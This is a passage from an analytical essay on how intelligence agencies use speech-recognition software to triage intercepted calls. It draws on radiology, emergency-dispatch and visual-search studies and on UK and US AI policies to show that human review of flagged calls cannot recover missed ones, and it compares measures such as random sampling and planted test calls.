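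Radiologists, like linguists, interpret difficult material for a living, so they are a closer comparison than online fact-checkers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They judged the answers against the combined opinion of five specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

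The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but made those who were already confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong less accurate. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent.

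Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine evidence:

final log-odds = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds from one's own reading

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. An ideal reasoner would give full weight to both sources but count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new.

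A linguist could make the second mistake with a transcript. Suppose the linguist starts from even odds that a call is relevant, listens to it and raises the odds to 3 to 1, while the software's score alone implies 4 to 1. If the two judgements were independent, the combined odds would be 12 to 1, or a 92 per cent chance. But if both depend on the same half-heard word, the software adds little and the odds should stay close to 3 or 4 to 1. A linguist who still used 12 to 1 would be too confident, even if they trusted the software no more than their own judgement.

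Background knowledge probably helps linguists too, as clinical history helped the radiologists. A linguist may know that a man calls his cousin "the doctor" or never phones on Fridays, information that software working only from the audio lacks. But the radiologists examined every X-ray they received, so the experiment shows how predictions affect the reading of a case, not which cases people leave unread.

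### Machine alerts on emergency calls

The closest parallel in audio comes from Copenhagen, where software analysed live emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. In a randomised trial published in 2021, Blomberg and colleagues examined 169,049 calls, of which the software flagged 5,242. Dispatchers received an alert for about half the flagged calls, chosen at random, and followed normal procedure without an alert for the rest.

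Doctors later confirmed cardiac arrest in 654 of the flagged calls, about one in eight. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of these arrests with an alert and 90.5 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is compatible with effects ranging from a gain of about seven percentage points to a slight loss. The dispatchers had little room to improve on these calls and may have discounted the alerts because most were false.

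The trial is unusually realistic, with trained listeners, real calls and serious consequences. It suggests that a flag adds little for an expert who is already listening closely. But the dispatchers answered every call, flagged or not, and could ask the caller whether the patient was breathing. In a queue of intercepted calls, the flag may determine whether anyone listens at all, and analysts cannot question the speakers.

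The software detected 85 per cent of confirmed cardiac arrests, more than dispatchers did without alerts. An emergency service that answered only the flagged calls would miss the other 15 per cent. The trial could not test for this kind of omission error because it randomised alerts only on calls the software had flagged.

### Rare targets

People also miss what they are looking for more often when it rarely appears. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

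Part of this effect may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that they had often pressed "no" out of habit and noticed the mistake immediately. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among specialists in 2013. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

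These experiments used images, so the size of the effect in speech is uncertain. A linguist who plays a whole call can't skip part of it the way the eye skips part of a picture. But the linguist may stop the call after 30 seconds of family news, because hundreds of similar calls contained nothing else, or let it play without paying much attention.

If the effect holds for speech, a good ranking would bring analysts more relevant calls and help them stay alert by making those calls common at the top of the queue. Further down, where relevant calls are scarce, analysts would be more likely to miss one even when they played it.

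People who check a random sample of unflagged calls would be most at risk of overlooking relevant ones, because on the invented day they would hear about 550 calls for each relevant one. If they overlooked 30 per cent of the relevant calls, the sample would understate the number the machine failed to flag by 30 per cent. Mixing planted relevant calls into the sample would show how many the listeners overlook, but planting too many would make relevant calls seem common and the listeners seem more accurate than they are.

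## Which errors human review can catch

Agencies usually respond to concerns about wrong transcripts and scores by citing human review. Most of the human checks in public policies come after the software has selected the calls, so they protect against wrong reports much better than against missed calls. A reviewer who plays every flagged call can discard all the false alarms, but can't recover a relevant call that the software never flagged.

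### What agencies say people do

In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights described bulk interception in four stages. An agency intercepts communications and stores them briefly, applies search terms and other selectors, has analysts examine the matches, and then keeps, uses and perhaps shares the results. People choose selectors at the second stage and judge calls at the third, but they can judge only calls that matched the selectors. The court was ruling on people's rights, so it did not assess how many relevant calls the searches found.

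GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, the British agency's 2021 paper on AI ethics, describes a similar division of work. GCHQ wrote that software could help it triage its data and flag significant conclusions, which a human analyst would review before anyone acted on them. It calls this "augmented intelligence" and cites a study by Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva that it had commissioned from the defence think tank RUSI. GCHQ said it expected to work this way when software makes predictions about individuals. It did not promise human review of everything, and it said some cyber defences have to act before a person can approve them.

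British law requires other steps. An interception warrant needs a minister's authorisation and an independent judicial commissioner's approval, and analysts must show that an intrusion into someone's privacy is necessary and proportionate. According to GCHQ, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the use of surveillance powers, regularly audits the reasons analysts give. These audits can catch an analyst who looked at a call without good reason, but they are unlikely to catch a relevant call that nobody opened, because nobody had to give a reason for leaving it unopened.

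The GCHQ paper has no figures for compliance or accuracy. The website about:intel welcomed its openness but criticised it for proposing vague ethics instead of concrete rules based on human rights.

American guidance deals with misses more directly. The US *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) lists questions for staff who build, buy or use AI, including at which points, if any, a person must take part in a decision, what harm false negatives could do, and whether the system's results could create a feedback loop. It suggests recall as one measure of performance. Staff should also consider how the person accountable for a system might introduce their own biases.

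These are good questions to ask about a queue of calls, but the guide is explicitly "not a checklist". An agency could decide that nobody needs to check the calls below its threshold, record its reasons and still have followed the guide. Acharya (2020), in *Director of National Intelligence Releases Six Principles for Ethical AI*, reports that officials were still considering the role of the human in the loop, and gives the example of a voice-to-text tool trained on a particular dialect.

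The US *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* call for human judgement especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. A report based on a wrong transcript could do that, but failing to flag a relevant call usually wouldn't. An agency that put its reviewers where rights were most at risk would therefore assign nearly all of them to flagged calls.

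### The US rules in late 2026

In January 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, issued a binding directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under it, staff remain accountable for any analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace the AI's findings. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance. They must also follow the 2020 ethics guidance, which gives its list of questions more force than when it was published.

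An analyst can use the right to reject a finding to dismiss a false keyword hit, but not to catch a call that was wrongly scored below the threshold, because that call produces no finding. The directive also sets no fixed interval for audits, and it requires only that the intelligence community's own staff can review the results.

Agencies must normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. This could help with the problem reported at Unit 8200, where commanders couldn't tell which findings came from software and which came from people. It is less clear whether a linguist's own translation would need a label if software had only ranked the call highly, and a label can't alert readers to the calls that software ranked low.

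The directive's status is now uncertain. ODNI based parts of it on NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), which was issued in October 2024 with a companion framework for managing AI risks. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

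That wording almost certainly covers the October 2024 framework, although the US Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics* web page still listed it in July 2026. The new memorandum doesn't mention ODNI's directive, ICD 505. The directive also rests on statutes and an older executive order, and its rules on staff accountability don't depend on NSM-25, so they may well remain in force, but its impact assessments and minimum risk practices do depend on it. The 2020 principles are still on an archived ODNI site, where a notice says only that the site is no longer updated.

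A White House memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex. No public copy of the policy is known. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties and calls for reliable, controllable AI, but it doesn't specify any point at which a person must review intelligence analysis. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to constitutional rights. The new policy or the annex could still set stricter rules.

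Officials still describe the analyst's job as reviewing what software flags. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), a trade article promoting an industry conference, reports that the CIA plans to have AI triage material and identify trends for analysts to review. The head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate said his agency was also exploring AI triage, to get analysts "to the nuggets" faster. Neither statement was specifically about phone calls.

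### Listening, approval and audit

US analytic standards apply mainly once an analyst has something to report. ICD 203, the main directive on these standards, requires analysts to be objective, to be aware of their own assumptions and to use practical methods to reveal bias. ICD 206 covers how they cite their sources. ODNI wants AI tools, where relevant, to let staff comply with both. An analyst who reports from a garbled transcript may well breach these standards, but if the call never reaches the analyst, there is no report to assess.

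None of these public policies appears to require a linguist to listen to a recording before reporting from its transcript. The closest is the Israeli military's statement that an Arabic speaker should check translations, but there is no public record of how often this happens.

The FBI has published a little more about how well its staff review one another's work, but the figures are old and cover linguists rather than software.

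| What a person does | Example | Is it binding? | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chooses search terms** | GCHQ analysts justify intrusions as necessary and proportionate | Yes, under UK law | IPCO audits the reasons; GCHQ's paper has no figures |
| **Opens flagged items** | GCHQ's augmented intelligence model | No, GCHQ states it as an expectation | No public figures |
| **Listens before reporting** | Israeli military's check by an Arabic speaker | Unclear | No public figures |
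| **Reviews finished work** | FBI quality control of linguists | Yes, as internal policy | 17 of 151 reviews unsatisfactory in 2004 |
| **Audits the software** | ODNI's directive | Yes, if it is still in force | No public results |

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, has interviewed analysts on the subject. Its security research centre wrote a report on AI and strategic decisions for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers. According to the UK government's summary, the report shows that AI can find patterns that humans cannot and help analysts make sense of complex problems. Alexander Babuta, the centre's director, who also worked on the RUSI study, says in UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute report advises AI to be embraced in security* that AI also creates new kinds of uncertainty, which someone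 has to explain to the people making high-stakes decisions.

Interviews are a good way to learn what analysts need to know about a tool, why they distrust it, and which errors they have found in its transcripts. But interviews reveal little about what the tool misses, because analysts can't describe calls they never knew about. Decision-makers face the same difficulty, because the uncertainty stated in a report covers only the evidence its writer had. A report that "three calls support this" could include careful confidence scores for all three and no estimate of how many others the search missed.

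### A perfect check of every flagged call

On the invented day with 10,000 calls, software with the looser threshold flags about 430, of which 32 or 33 are relevant. Suppose linguists play all the flagged calls and judge each one correctly. After nearly 29 hours of listening, they have discarded 398 false alarms and raised precision from about 7.5 to 100 per cent. Recall is still 65 per cent, because the software did not flag the other 17 or 18 relevant calls and the linguists never heard them.

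The arithmetic is the same for any queue:

final recall = share of relevant calls flagged × share of flagged relevant calls that reviewers recognise

Linguists can recognise at most 100 per cent of the relevant calls they hear, so reviewing flagged calls can lower recall but never raise it. If they recognised only 90 per cent, final recall would be about 59 per cent. A second reviewer who caught nine-tenths of the relevant calls the first one missed would bring it back to 64 per cent. Adding more reviewers could not raise it above 65 per cent, because they would hear only the flagged calls.

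This check is still worth having because false alarms and wrong transcripts can lead to someone's arrest. A linguist who plays the Belgrade call can hear the "not" that the recogniser dropped, and may also notice an important remark elsewhere in the call that the software missed.

A reviewer who catches one error can use it to find other calls. If a linguist hears "Belgrade" where the transcript has "bell grade", they can add "bell grade" to the search list so that the software finds stored calls with the same error. But the linguist discovers the error only if something else brought that call to the top of the queue. If the recogniser transcribes a dialect so badly that calls in it never produce a hit, reviewers will never see those errors.

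### How other leads recover missed calls

Analysts recover some of the calls that the software misses by searching stored calls again, following a target's contacts or learning about a plot from another source. How many they recover depends largely on why the software missed the calls.

A retrospective search works best when the software transcribed a call correctly but nobody had yet thought to search for the right word. If the software garbled the call, a new search of the same transcript may fail too. Suppose each missed call on the invented day also contains a second useful word, spoken once. If the software had a 50 per cent chance of detecting that word in any call, searching for it would recover about nine of the 17 or 18 misses.

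The result is much worse if half the lines are clear and half are so bad that the software has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting each word. The software then misses about 22 relevant calls in the original search, about 21 of them on bad lines. Searching for the second word recovers only three or four. The second search also requires the agency to have kept the recordings, and a call about Friday's delivery may be of little use if an analyst finds it on Saturday.

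Contacts and voices are better leads for these calls because they don't depend on the recogniser getting the words right. An analyst who learns that a phone number belongs to a courier can play the courier's calls even if their transcripts are useless. The NSA's experience in Afghanistan suggests that software can sometimes recognise a target's voice on channels too noisy for a word search. Such leads work best for finding calls by people the agency already knows about, or by people in touch with them. They are little help in finding a first call between two people it doesn't know who are using new phones, and someone still has to find time to play the calls they turn up.

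Missing a call may do no harm if the agency learns the same information from another source, such as an informant who reports the meeting that the call arranged. Agencies want to know about events, so recall measured as the share of relevant calls found can understate how much they know.

A missed call can lead analysts to doubt a good source. Suppose an informant's report of a plot has an even chance of being true. If it is true, there is an 80 per cent chance that the plotters mention the plot in one intercepted call, and the software finds 65 per cent of such calls. An analyst searches and finds nothing. If we ignore false alarms, the chance that the report is true should fall from 50 to about 32 per cent. An analyst who assumed that the search found every relevant call would put it at 17 per cent, and might drop the informant's report.

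These replies show that an agency doesn't depend entirely on one ranking. Reviewing flagged calls is still no better at finding missed calls, because agencies recover those through a new word, a phone number or a human source. None of the public policies includes a count of the missed calls agencies recover this way.

### Listening at random

Any measure that uses linguists' time leaves them less time to play calls from the queue. On the invented day, a team with ten hours can play 150 calls. The first 122 have the strongest hits and include about 22 relevant calls. The remaining 28 have weaker hits, and only about one in 30 is relevant. If the team spent two of its hours on something else, it would play 30 fewer calls and miss about 1.3 more relevant calls a day.

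If it spent those two hours on 30 random unflagged calls, it would find a relevant one about every 18 days. Random review is an inefficient way to recover missed calls, but it can reveal failures nobody predicted, give an estimate of recall and supply training examples from outside the usual queue. An agency might do it for a few months after introducing a new recogniser, then do less of it.

Random listening also intrudes on privacy, since nearly everyone whose call a linguist plays will have said nothing relevant. GCHQ's paper argues that AI can reduce intrusion because analysts review less personal data, and random listening gives up some of that benefit. GCHQ assesses necessity and proportionality when it tests AI on real intercepts, so it already has a procedure for deciding whether a random sample is justified. Whether it has ever approved one is not public.

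There is little evidence that random checks work on calls. The FBI's check of material marked "Not Pertinent" covered only calls a linguist had already heard, and the auditors published no results.

### Planting test calls

Planted calls take more preparation but much less listening. If writing and recording each one took two hours of staff time, a set of 100 would take 200 hours, the same as 20 days of the team's listening. The agency could then run the set through the software whenever it changed a threshold or bought a new recogniser, without using any linguist's time. This would show whether the change had made the software worse. GCHQ warns that an AI system can also get worse as the material it handles changes, so the agency would need new test calls to keep up with new slang, phones and targets.

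The agency can also pass the flagged test calls on to analysts without telling them which calls are tests. Suppose the software flags 65 out of 100 relevant test calls and the analysts recognise 52 of those as relevant. The software has missed 35 calls and the analysts 13, so a better recogniser or a lower threshold would probably help more than another round of review. If the analysts miss more calls than the software does, the agency should look at their workload and training instead.

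The hospital breast-screening study is the best evidence for this kind of test. It showed that planted cases can reveal what people miss in a real workflow. No public study has used planted cases to measure what an intelligence agency's speech software misses.

### Judging a call before reading the transcript

Listening to a call and writing down a judgement before seeing the transcript protects an analyst from the transcript's suggestions. In the New Zealand experiment, nobody heard the police officer's phrase until the researchers suggested it. Listening first can catch a wrong or missing word in a call that someone plays, but not in calls that nobody plays.

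Hiding the transcript at first takes almost no extra time for an analyst who already plays every call, but it would remove most of the benefit for one who scans transcripts. At the speeds in the Boston experiments, a person with ten hours would get through about 190 calls instead of 545, so an agency that imposed the rule on its whole queue could cause more misses than it prevented.

It makes more sense to apply the rule to calls that analysts intend to report. On the invented day there are about 23 of these, and a colleague who hadn't seen the transcripts could play them all in about an hour and a half. ICD 203 already requires practical methods of revealing bias, so US agencies could adopt the rule without changing their standards. Nobody has publicly tested it on linguists with intercepted calls.

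### Adding a second recogniser

A second recogniser can flag calls that the first one missed. If both perform as well as the software on the invented day, and their errors are unrelated, flagging every call that either picks out raises recall from 65 to 84 per cent. It also raises false alarms from 398 to about 780, so playing all the flagged calls would take 55 hours.

The two recognisers' errors are probably related, since both will make more errors on a bad line and may have been trained on similar speech. If half the lines are clear and half are bad, as in the earlier example, adding the second recogniser raises recall only from 55 to 65 per cent. A system that works more differently, such as one that searches a phonetic index, might raise recall more.

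A team with ten hours of listening time also can't play most of the extra calls. If the agency used the stricter threshold for both recognisers and put the calls that both flag first, the team would hear about 25 relevant calls, compared with 23 with one recogniser, even if the recognisers' errors were unrelated. The second recogniser would add more if the agency had spare listening time or used disagreements between the two to choose which unflagged calls to sample.

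There is little evidence on how often two recognisers miss different calls. In the Language Log clip, only one recogniser kept the question, but that is a single example. The British agencies' 2009 test did not show whether IBM's software caught any words that BBN's missed. An agency could measure this cheaply by running two recognisers on the same planted calls.

### Reserving time for poorly recognised languages

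An agency can set aside some of its listening time for languages and dialects that its software handles badly. Otherwise, calls in them will tend to stay at the bottom of a shared queue, behind clearer calls with higher scores. GCHQ acknowledges that some speech recognition software has not worked properly for large parts of society.

Reserved time is wasted if linguists cannot choose calls better than the ranking they distrust. If only one in 200 calls in a dialect is relevant, as in the whole invented queue, 30 calls chosen at random would yield at most one relevant call a week. About one in 23 of the reserved calls would have to be relevant to match what the team gives up by leaving the main queue for two hours. Linguists might reach that rate by choosing calls from known numbers, calls with matched voices or calls from a day when other sources report unusual activity.

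Reserving linguists' time for calls the software transcribes poorly may be worthwhile even when it finds fewer relevant calls overall. Ten more calls about a familiar smuggling group may be less useful than the first one about a group whose dialect the software can't transcribe. The linguists would also learn new names and slang for the search list, and recordings of these calls could help train a better recogniser if the agency paid to have them transcribed. No agency has published a comparison of teams with and without reserved time.

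| Measure | What it can reach | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random listening** | Any kind of missed call, but very few of them | About 1.3 relevant calls a day for two hours' listening; intrusion on people who said nothing relevant | Sound statistics; no agency results |
| **Planted calls** | The kinds of miss that testers think of | About 200 hours to prepare 100 calls | Hospital screening |
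| **Judgement before transcript** | Wrong or missing words in calls someone plays | About 90 minutes a day for reported calls | Priming experiments on students |
| **Second recogniser** | Misses that the first system doesn't share | Computing, and up to twice as many false alarms | Almost none on overlapping misses |
| **Reserved listening time** | Calls in badly recognised languages | About 1.3 relevant calls a day for two hours' listening | None published |

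The table's figures come from the invented day, so a real agency's would differ. Planted calls are probably the best place to start, because they take little listening time and show whether the software or the analysts are missing more calls. A small random sample can then reveal kinds of misses the testers didn't think of. Reserved time is easier to justify if the planted calls show much lower recall in one language than in the others.

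A June 2026 White House memorandum created an opportunity to require such tests. It gave the director of national intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The methods may stay partly classified. If they measure only word error rates and the accuracy of flagged results, a speech system could pass every test even if analysts never heard a third of the relevant calls. Checking whether the software flags planted calls would let the agencies measure recall before they put a system to work.
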